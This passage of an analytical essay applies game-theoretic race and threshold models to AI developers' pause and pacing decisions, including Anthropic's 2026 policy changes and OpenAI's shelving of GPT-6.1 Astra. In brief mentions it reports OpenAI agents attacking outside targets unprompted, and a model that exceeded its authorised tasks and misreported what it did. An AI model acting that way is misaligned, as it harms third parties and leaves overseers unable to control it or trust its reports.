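The third column shows why level firms may pause when they are just above the safety threshold but race when they are far above it. A pause does not make existing systems safe, so the firms face the risk for as long as they wait, and their profits do not grow in the meantime. With a 26% yearly risk, they would wait 2.3 years for safety research to catch up, but not three. Self-interest may therefore support an early slowdown but not a late one, even though the late one is needed more.

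In this model, pacing can be an equilibrium whenever both firms prefer it to racing, because each firm sees at once if the other speeds up and can respond before the other gets a head start. In a variant, a firm's new capabilities stay hidden until it deploys them, and the last column shows how long that delay can be before a firm gains by cheating. Fudenberg and Koh conclude that outside evaluators who report on internal progress could make cooperation easier. In the variant, however, hidden systems pose no danger until deployment. If an unreleased system could cause the disaster, its discovery might come too late.

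Faster safety research also helps, both by making the race safer and by reducing what firms gain from outrunning the threshold. If the threshold in the example rose at three quarters of racing speed, a yearly risk of 26% would be enough to make pacing stable and racing unstable.

### A frontrunner and a laggard

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Edward Roussel and colleagues model two states, a frontrunner and a laggard, that each choose once, at the same time, whether to race towards superintelligence or pause. Racing against a rival that pauses improves a state's chance of winning. A winner that raced has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe, while a winner that paused has no such risk. If there is no catastrophe, winning is worth 1 and losing is worth $1 - W$, where $W$ is the winner's advantage. In a catastrophe, each state loses $C$, which can be greater than 1.

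The model has four possible outcomes. In "Preemption", both race. In "Trust", both pause or both race, depending on what each expects of the other. In "Subversion", the frontrunner pauses and the laggard races. In "Safe Harmony", both pause. The table shows which values of $C$ lead to each outcome when the winner takes everything ($W = 1$) and a lead in capability matters a lot ($\sigma = 0.1$).

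| Frontrunner's chance of winning if both act alike | Preemption | Subversion | Trust | Safe Harmony |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | below 1.6 | never | 1.6–8.9 | above 8.9 |
| 73% | below 2.8 | never | 2.8–4.3 | above 4.3 |
| 88% | below 1.4 | 1.4–3.6 | never | above 3.6 |

Evenly matched rivals will pause without trusting each other only if the catastrophe is almost nine times as bad as winning is good. A clear frontrunner has less to gain by racing, since it will probably win anyway. The laggard is the obstacle to a joint pause because, in the bottom row, racing against a paused frontrunner raises its chance of winning from 12% to 38%. If $C$ is above 3.6, the catastrophe is bad enough that the laggard pauses too, because it knows that the frontrunner will.

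These results assume that a pause removes all danger, that pausing sacrifices only a better chance of winning, and that one of the two states still ends up with a safe superintelligence. If a pause left some risk or delayed the benefits for decades, states would have less reason to choose it.

In Roussel and colleagues' model, somebody always wins, and the parameter called technological uncertainty only makes the result depend less on capability and speed. Doubling it to 0.2 lowers the limits in the top row from 1.6 and 8.9 to about 0.8 and 2.2, because racing gives a smaller advantage when luck plays a larger part. They also report that uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible makes a pause more attractive, but the model gives little evidence for this because it leaves out the possibility that nobody succeeds.

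The paper argues that a moratorium is becoming more plausible because governments increasingly see the danger. Its evidence is open letters, opinion polls, summits and new safety institutes. These suggest that concern has grown, but they don't measure $C$, which is how bad a government thinks losing control would be compared with losing the race.

### The dispute over the prisoner's dilemma

In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) argue formally that the race can be a prisoner's dilemma. Two countries each choose baseline or accelerated development, and exactly one of them will build artificial general intelligence whatever they choose. The country that builds it gets $A$ and the other gets $B$. If both choose the same speed, each has an even chance of building it. If only one accelerates,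 the slower country's chance falls to $x$. If either accelerates, the added risk of catastrophe lowers both countries' expected payoffs by $K$.

Suppose that being first is worth 100, being second is worth 20, $x$ is 20% and $K$ is 10:

| | Country 2: baseline | Country 2: accelerated |
|---|---|---|
| **Country 1: baseline** | 60, 60 | 26, 74 |
| **Country 1: accelerated** | 74, 26 | 50, 50 |

Each country does better by accelerating whatever the other does, and both end with 50 instead of 60. In general, the game is a prisoner's dilemma if

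$$(0.5-x)(A-B) > K$$

The left side is what a country gains by improving its odds, here 24. If $K$ were 40, a country that accelerated against a cautious rival would get 44 instead of the 60 it would get by staying cautious, so mutual caution would be stable. Mutual acceleration would also be stable, with each country getting 20. The RAND report therefore shows which beliefs about the stakes would make the race a prisoner's dilemma, but it does not show that the race is one, despite the report's title.

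A repeated version of the game allows some cooperation even when the single choice is a prisoner's dilemma. In the example, assume the technology has a 10% chance of arriving each round and each country sticks to one speed throughout. Caution is then stable if it earns a country at least 1.6 more per round than accelerating would before the technology arrives. That might hold if haste caused damaging accidents, but not if the faster country also sold more products.

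*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 essay by a philosophy teacher, makes the opposing case. In its model, nothing happens if neither side builds superintelligence. If only one side builds it, that side always finishes first, and if both build it, each has an even chance of finishing first. With probability $q$, the first system is misaligned, which is a catastrophe for both sides. Otherwise, the side that finishes first gains $W$ and the other suffers a loss.

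A side whose rival holds back should hold back too if the risk of catastrophe outweighs the chance of winning. If the catastrophe is $k$ times as bad as winning is good, this happens when

$$q > \frac{1}{1+k}$$

Below that level the game is a prisoner's dilemma, and above it a stag hunt. If catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, a 10% risk is enough to make the game a stag hunt; if it is 99 times as bad, 1% is enough. The essay is partly a reply to Hunter Ash, who wrote that deterrence fails unless the probability of doom is "well north of 50%". In this model, a 50% threshold implies that human extinction is only as bad as winning is good.

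That comparison is the weakest part of the essay's case, because it assumes the ratio without measuring it. One reader objected that a leader might see victory as the difference between dying of old age and living almost indefinitely. A leader who valued winning more than they feared catastrophe would hold back only if the risk were above 50%. The essay notes that some heads of AI companies have put the risk at 10% or more, but it can't show that they consider catastrophe nine times as bad as winning is good.

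The essay's formula does not depend on how much a side loses if its rival wins, but the RAND model's result does. If coming second were worth −100 instead of 20 in the RAND model, the catastrophe cost needed to escape the prisoner's dilemma would rise from 24 to 60. The two differ because mutual restraint in the essay means that nobody wins, so neither side has to fear losing. In the RAND model, the countries only slow down, and each still has a 50% chance of coming second. Fear of losing is therefore a stronger argument against an agreement to develop carefully than against an agreement to stop.

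Even in the essay's model, the fear of losing affects how much trust an agreement needs. The table shows how sure a side must be that its rival will hold back before holding back is its own better choice, assuming that catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good.

| Chance of catastrophe | If losing is as bad as winning is good | If losing is as bad as catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 12% | 81% | 96% |
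| 20% | 44% | 80% |
| 50% | 11% | 38% |

At 12%, the game is already a stag hunt, but a government that dreads losing would need to be almost certain that its rival was not building in secret. The essay accepts that verification is the hard part. It quotes Ash, who worries about a rival that builds in secret, and Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worries that a country could break out of a treaty and gain a decisive lead. These fears are better reasons to doubt that countries can be sure of each other's restraint than to conclude that restraint can't be an equilibrium.

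The two models also treat the probability of catastrophe differently. Abraham and colleagues subtract a fixed amount for a catastrophe, and the winner still collects the prize. In the essay, a catastrophe replaces the prize, so a higher risk also makes winning worth less. Both models assume that a second racer does not increase the danger. The essay's author notes in a comment below it that if a losing side's misaligned system could also cause a catastrophe, holding back could be the only equilibrium at high risk, as in Conitzer's additive version.

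At high enough risk, the RAND report and the essay both describe a coordination game, as does Tan's model once it includes the possibility that nobody deploys. Tan criticises the RAND model for describing the choice before a race begins, when each side can still expect the other to cooperate. The remaining disagreement is about what each side should now expect of the other, which cannot be determined from the payoffs alone.

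### What two players leave out

Suppose a third developer joins Conitzer's second game, with $h = 1.5$, and a single racer still creates the whole risk. If two developers hold back and the third races, the two each lose 1.5 and gain nothing from their restraint, so they would do better to race. A treaty between the United States and China could be stable in a two-player model but collapse when a developer elsewhere caught up.

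Now suppose two careful developers can contain one reckless one, so the danger arises only when at least two of the three race. If two hold back, the third can race safely and gain 1 while they get 0. Neither of the two wants to start racing, because it would then expect to lose 0.5. Each of the three would rather be the one that races, so they must settle which two give up the benefit. A two-player game leaves out this kind of partial coalition and the outsider who free-rides on it. It can therefore make an agreement look harder than it is, if two out of three are enough, or easier, if the three cannot agree on which two hold back.

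Tan argues that the loss from a catastrophe still cancels out with any number of racers, as long as they all lose equally. Roussel and colleagues expect a pause to be harder to sustain with more states, but they have not modelled this.

Tan's two-player model also leaves out third parties that build no AI. Its "social planner" counts the harm from ruin twice, once for each racer. If the planner also counted eight other countries that would each suffer as much, the liability needed to make the leader as cautious as the planner would rise from $2D$ to $10D$. These countries might also change the payoffs that a two-player model takes as fixed, for instance by paying the racers to slow down or by refusing to supply chips to whichever one sped up.

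## How well the game describes frontier AI developers

In February 2026, the AI company Anthropic rewrote its safety policy because of what it called a "collective action problem". Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that the danger depends on what several developers do, so one that pauses alone may not make the world safer. This seems much like the threshold game, although LaCroix and Mohseni built their version to model researchers following norms, not companies facing a catastrophe.

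### Players, contributions and losses

The players could be companies, states or individual researchers. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) names five companies at or near the frontier: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, SpaceXAI and Meta. If all five must contribute, and each contribution is a fifth as large as the expected loss, each company should contribute only if it thinks each of the other four is at least 67% likely to do so. If the players are instead the United States and China, with the same ratio of contribution to loss, each needs to think the other is only 20% likely to contribute. A government also has more reason than a company to count the harm to its citizens, and it can force its own companies to comply.

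In July 2026, 1,224 employees of frontier AI companies also asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing AI progress. Their joint statement, which thezvi quotes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, describes every company and country as "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". Signing required little sacrifice, and the signatories asked for the means to slow down later rather than a slowdown now, so their number is weak evidence of how many companies would contribute.

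Developers can make some contributions without giving up much. Anthropic (2026) reports that it acted alone, and "at reasonable costs", in introducing one set of safeguards that make it harder for people with modest resources to use its models to develop chemical or biological weapons. If all contributions were like this, $c$ would be low and free riding would be a minor problem.

The cost of delay, however, depends on what rivals do. A company that delays alone loses customers to its rivals, but if every company delays, each mostly earns its money later. Suppose that in the six-company example, delay costs a company 15 million dollars if no rival delays, and 3 million less for each rival that does. The tipping share is then 22%, the stable mixture is 78%, and 97% of groups avert the disaster. With a fixed cost of 15 million, the tipping share is 29%, the stable mixture is 52%, and only 69%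 of groups avert the disaster. Treating the cost of delay as fixed therefore makes cooperation look harder than it is.

A long pause could cost so much that no company would choose it, even if its choice were decisive. This happens in the model whenever $c$ exceeds $rm$.

The loss is the hardest part of the game to estimate. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) worries that within 6 to 12 months, a group of AI agents could take over the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Most of that damage would fall on people outside the company responsible. In the six-company example, cooperation cannot last unless each company expects to lose at least 29% of its own wealth, however much everyone else loses.

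Companies may also disagree about the risk. Anthropic says its models pass most quick tests of dangerous biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low. But the tests don't show that the risk is high. The company calls this a "zone of ambiguity" and says the uncertainty weakened the case for action across the industry.

### Anthropic drops its promise to pause alone

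Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, required it to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety measures fell behind, according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. The promise did not depend on what rivals did. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced it with plans that it would carry out regardless of its rivals, and three commitments that depend on them:

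| Situation | Condition | Commitment |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic is ahead | It has or will soon have a highly capable model, and "clear evidence that no other competitor will soon develop such a model" | Delay as needed to contain catastrophic risk, "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead" |
| Rivals are careful | "Strong evidence" that all competitors with such models "are able to make strong arguments that catastrophic risk is contained" | Match or exceed their overall risk reduction, and delay until it can |
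| A rival has a better safeguard | The safeguard is a significant improvement that Anthropic could adopt "at comparable (or lower) effort or cost" | Make "a significant effort" to match it, but "not necessarily delay" |

These are the terms of version 3.0, which Anthropic had revised three times by the end of May.

The first two commitments make sense in a threshold game. When Anthropic is far ahead, it is effectively a group of one, and its own caution decides the outcome. When every rival is careful, Anthropic's caution is the last contribution needed, as in a game where everyone must contribute. But neither commitment covers a partial coalition. If three careful companies out of six were enough to prevent catastrophe and two rivals were already careful, Anthropic's caution would be decisive, yet the policy would not require it to delay.

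If every company adopted only the second commitment, it might never take effect, because each would wait for evidence that the others were already safe. Someone would have to act first, as with the conditional cooperators in Hilbe and colleagues' model.

Anthropic's argument also goes beyond the threshold game, in which a lone contributor wastes its money but doesn't harm the group. Anthropic argues that a lone pause could make things worse, because "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" and careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. This may be true, but it is also convenient for a company that would lose business by pausing. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic writes that the situation it fears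 "has not yet arisen", so it changed its policy because of what it expected rivals to do.

Free riding was only one of Anthropic's reasons. It also expected that some of the stricter safeguards might be impossible for any company to build alone, and it cites a RAND report that describes security against the most capable state attackers as "currently not possible". A company is not free riding when it fails to supply a safeguard that it cannot build.

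### Amodei's call to pace the frontier

Seven months later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow down. He said that AI was increasingly speeding up its own development, and he cited an incident that summer involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in which a group of OpenAI's agents had attacked outside targets unprompted.

Amodei's plan has three steps. First, each company gives outside evaluators the kind of access employees have. Anthropic committed to this step immediately, whatever its rivals did. Second, companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, which Amodei wrote "requires industry-wide coordination". Third, democratic governments try to reach agreement with authoritarian ones, which he wrote "requires global coordination".

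The slowdown itself therefore depends on others acting too, much as the threshold game predicts. Admitting evaluators is a smaller sacrifice, and it could help companies trust one another enough to make larger ones. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) proposed legislation that would include speed limits on AI that improves itself. Amodei said Anthropic had taken some first steps towards following it voluntarily.

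Anthropic may also have private reasons to want a slowdown. Karpf (2026) points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that the company was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. A rule that slowed every company equally could protect its lead. Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would buy time "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Anthropic may still sincerely fear catastrophe, but its call for a slowdown is by itself weak evidence of what it would give up.

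Amodei's November essay also describes a private benefit from safety work. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice attracted them to Anthropic, and says those companies then become much more interested in that practice. Where this works, a practice may leave a company better off overall, and companies will adopt it without any agreement. He also says Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. If so, it has sometimes accepted a loss without waiting for other companies to do the same.

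Amodei makes one promise in the essay without mentioning rivals. He believes that AI can be built safely but adds that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". That condition is much harder to meet than finding one model unsafe, and the promise is in tension with the February argument that stopping alone could make the world less safe.

### OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra

On September 28, 2026, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that the company had expected the model to be much better than GPT-6 Astra at working without human help. But according to *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026), it did worse than GPT-6 Astra in two evaluations, one testing whether it stayed within its authorised tasks and the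 other whether it accurately reported what it had done.

Jackson describes the decision as "seemingly unilateral". Some users promised to switch to Anthropic's models in response, and the news came just before OpenAI's developer event. A selfish player in the threshold game would accept such drawbacks only if it thought its contribution might determine whether the group reached the threshold.

Private reasons offer a simpler explanation. An agent that exceeds its instructions and hides what it has done is a bad product. Suppose shelving it costs a company 10 million dollars in sales but spares it a 20% chance of an accident that would cost 60 million. Shelving it then saves the company 2 million on average, so the company should do so whatever its rivals do. If the accident would cost 45 million, shelving has a net cost of 1 million, and the decision again depends on the rivals. But the tipping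 share in the six-company example is then only 5%, compared with 20% when contributing costs 10 million.

Cancelling a release is also a limited contribution. OpenAI said it would keep using the same base model for later versions, and a model can cause harm inside a company before its release. OpenAI's earlier pause in training and evaluation matches the game more closely. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, dated August 18, gave two grounds for concern: the Hugging Face incident, and early evidence that an upcoming model might reach the "Critical" level for cyberattacks in OpenAI's safety framework. Both concerned OpenAI's own systems, not its rivals' behaviour.

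OpenAI later asked for shared rules. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had already hinted at a pact between companies in an interview described in *OpenAI's Sam Altman hints at pact with other AI companies* (Oreskovic, 2026). On November 30, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, he and Greg Brockman called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), the company said its pause had put it at a competitive disadvantage and argued that a developer that holds back alone can fall behind. This suggests that OpenAI could accept the disadvantage of a short pause but might not accept that of a long one.

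In all three cases, the companies took some measures alone that were less burdensome or benefited themselves, and sought coordination for the more burdensome ones. The threshold game predicts this, but so do race models. The six-company game makes a more distinctive prediction, that a company will do less once enough others contribute. Neither company gives that as a reason for doing less, and in its second commitment Anthropic promises more caution when all its rivals are careful, which is evidence against the prediction.

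### The assumptions that fit worst

In the game, any three contributors are as good as any other three, but real developers are not interchangeable. If the danger comes from the most advanced system, a pause by the leading company may achieve a lot, but a pause by a company far behind achieves little. The assumption of equal players is easiest to defend for safety work that helps equally whoever does it, such as research that everyone can use. The companies with the lowest costs can supply that work.

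Contributions are also rarely all or nothing. Amodei writes that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". However, many decisions have only two options, such as whether to release a model or start a training run. Even in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, where firms can choose any speed, the main patterns of behaviour use only three speeds.

The assumption that compliance is visible is a bigger problem. Anthropic concedes that it will often know too little about its rivals to tell whether the conditions for its commitments hold. If all four of its rivals were careful, and each had an independent 80% chance of being able to prove it, Anthropic would have proof from all four only 41% of the time. If outside evaluators raised each chance to 95%, it would have proof 81% of the time. Such evaluators are the best argument for the assumption. Anthropic had begun working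 with them by November, and OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce in a similar role.

The game also leaves out any prize for defecting, although Karpf notes that Anthropic was promoting a potential market of 30 trillion dollars. A modeller can include lost sales in $c$, which works well enough if those losses are about the same whatever rivals do, but badly if the first company to finish takes most of the market.

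Learning by imitation is the hardest assumption to defend. In LaCroix and Mohseni's model, each group faces its own disaster, so contributing can spread because groups that contribute do better. A global catastrophe leaves no other groups to learn from, and if it is irreversible, nobody can use the lesson afterwards. Until it happens, a contributor in the six-company example has 90 million dollars and a defector has 100 million, whether the risk is 1% or 50%, so companies that copied the highest earner would behave as if there were no risk.

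One defence of the model is that its players compare expected payoffs, which already include the chance of a disaster, so they don't have to see one. But that replaces learning with foresight, and a company with foresight would do better to work out how its own choice changes the risk. Comparing expected payoffs also doesn't favour cooperation within a single group, where defectors still get higher payoffs than cooperators.

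A better defence is that companies copy practices and learn from smaller accidents. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted frameworks broadly similar to Anthropic's within months of its first policy. After the Hugging Face incident, Amodei urged every frontier company to "act as if" it had happened to them. Developers can learn a lot this way about dangers that first appear in a mild form, but they would learn much less about an AI system that behaved well until it was powerful enough to do irreversible harm. The companies that copied Anthropic's framework also had no evidence that it could prevent a catastrophe.

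### Is there a dilemma at all?

An opposing view is that private and collective interests in the pace of AI are nearly the same. On this view, the people who run AI companies already have every reason to avoid an extinction-level disaster because they would die in it too. Axios reported in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) that Altman told reporters pacing AI was "in everyone's interest". His remark could fit this view, but it could also fit a prisoner's dilemma, where joint restraint is also in everyone's interest.

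Even if developers do face a dilemma, cooperation might not be hard. Grace (2026) observes in *An easy coordination problem?* that Altman, Amodei, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis all say AI poses a huge risk, and asks what stops them from agreeing among themselves. One obstacle is that Meta and Chinese developers could continue without them. Another is the law, since Amodei writes that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support.

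The opposing view is most persuasive when the risk is large. Suppose a founder owns 2% of a company worth a trillion dollars, and a month's delay would cost the company 1% of its value but lower the chance of extinction by half a percentage point. The founder would give up $200 million of a $20 billion stake to remove a 1-in-200 chance of death. Many people would accept that trade, even if they cared about nobody else.

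If the month lowered the risk by only 0.05 percentage points, the founder might reasonably refuse to pay the same price to remove a 1-in-2,000 chance of death. But if the disaster would cost everyone else $100 trillion, less than a year's world output, the delay would save them $50 billion on average, five times what it cost the company. Even a developer with no rivals could go too fast, because most of the harm would fall on other people. Fudenberg and Koh leave that harm out of their firms' payoffs and note that including it would make pacing easier to sustain.

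Delay can also harm outsiders. Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If a month's delay cost the public more than 50 billion dollars in lost benefits, the founder in the second example would be right to refuse it, even from the public's point of view. Private and public interests therefore coincide when the danger is large enough that the founders want to wait too, or so small that waiting isn't worth it for anyone. Between those extremes, developers can go too fast even if they all understand the risk.

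### An index of coordination difficulty

In December 2025, Ali Dasdan proposed a "Tragedy Index" that scores how hard problems are to solve through coordination. The corrected version of *The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan, 2026) gives governance of transformative AI the highest score of the cases assessed, above climate change, nuclear weapons and bank runs.

The index grades five conditions: there are several independent actors; each has two options and can harm the others; each does better by defecting, whatever the others do; everyone would be better off if all cooperated; and agreements are hard to enforce. Dasdan proves that the third and fourth conditions together guarantee a single equilibrium that is worse for everyone than cooperation. Computer proof checkers have verified this result and the arithmetic of the index. The grades are matters of judgement that the checkers cannot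 verify, and Dasdan calls the index heuristic.

The most doubtful condition for AI is that defecting always yields a higher payoff than cooperating. It fails in the six-company game, where a company gains by making the third contribution, and in the high-risk races that are stag hunts. Dasdan accepts that AI development is a prisoner's dilemma only if certain payoff conditions hold. The index's grade for AI depends partly on whether developers face a prisoner's dilemma, so the index can't settle that question.

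A single score also doesn't show which remedy might work, since two problems with similar scores could need quite different ones. Economists usually model a bank run as a coordination problem, in which people withdraw their money because they expect others to. Deposit insurance can stop a run by changing that expectation, often without paying anything out. Such insurance would not stop a company that gained by racing even when its rivals held back.

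Dasdan's broader comparison with arms control is more informative, because it covers eight separate dimensions and finds AI less favourable for coordination on most of them. Dasdan also gives an exact condition under which the threat of ending cooperation can sustain it in a repeated game, so even the highest score doesn't rule out cooperation. The paper's statement that voluntary pauses "fail to materialize" is already too strong. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models after the July incident, although that was one company responding to its own accident.
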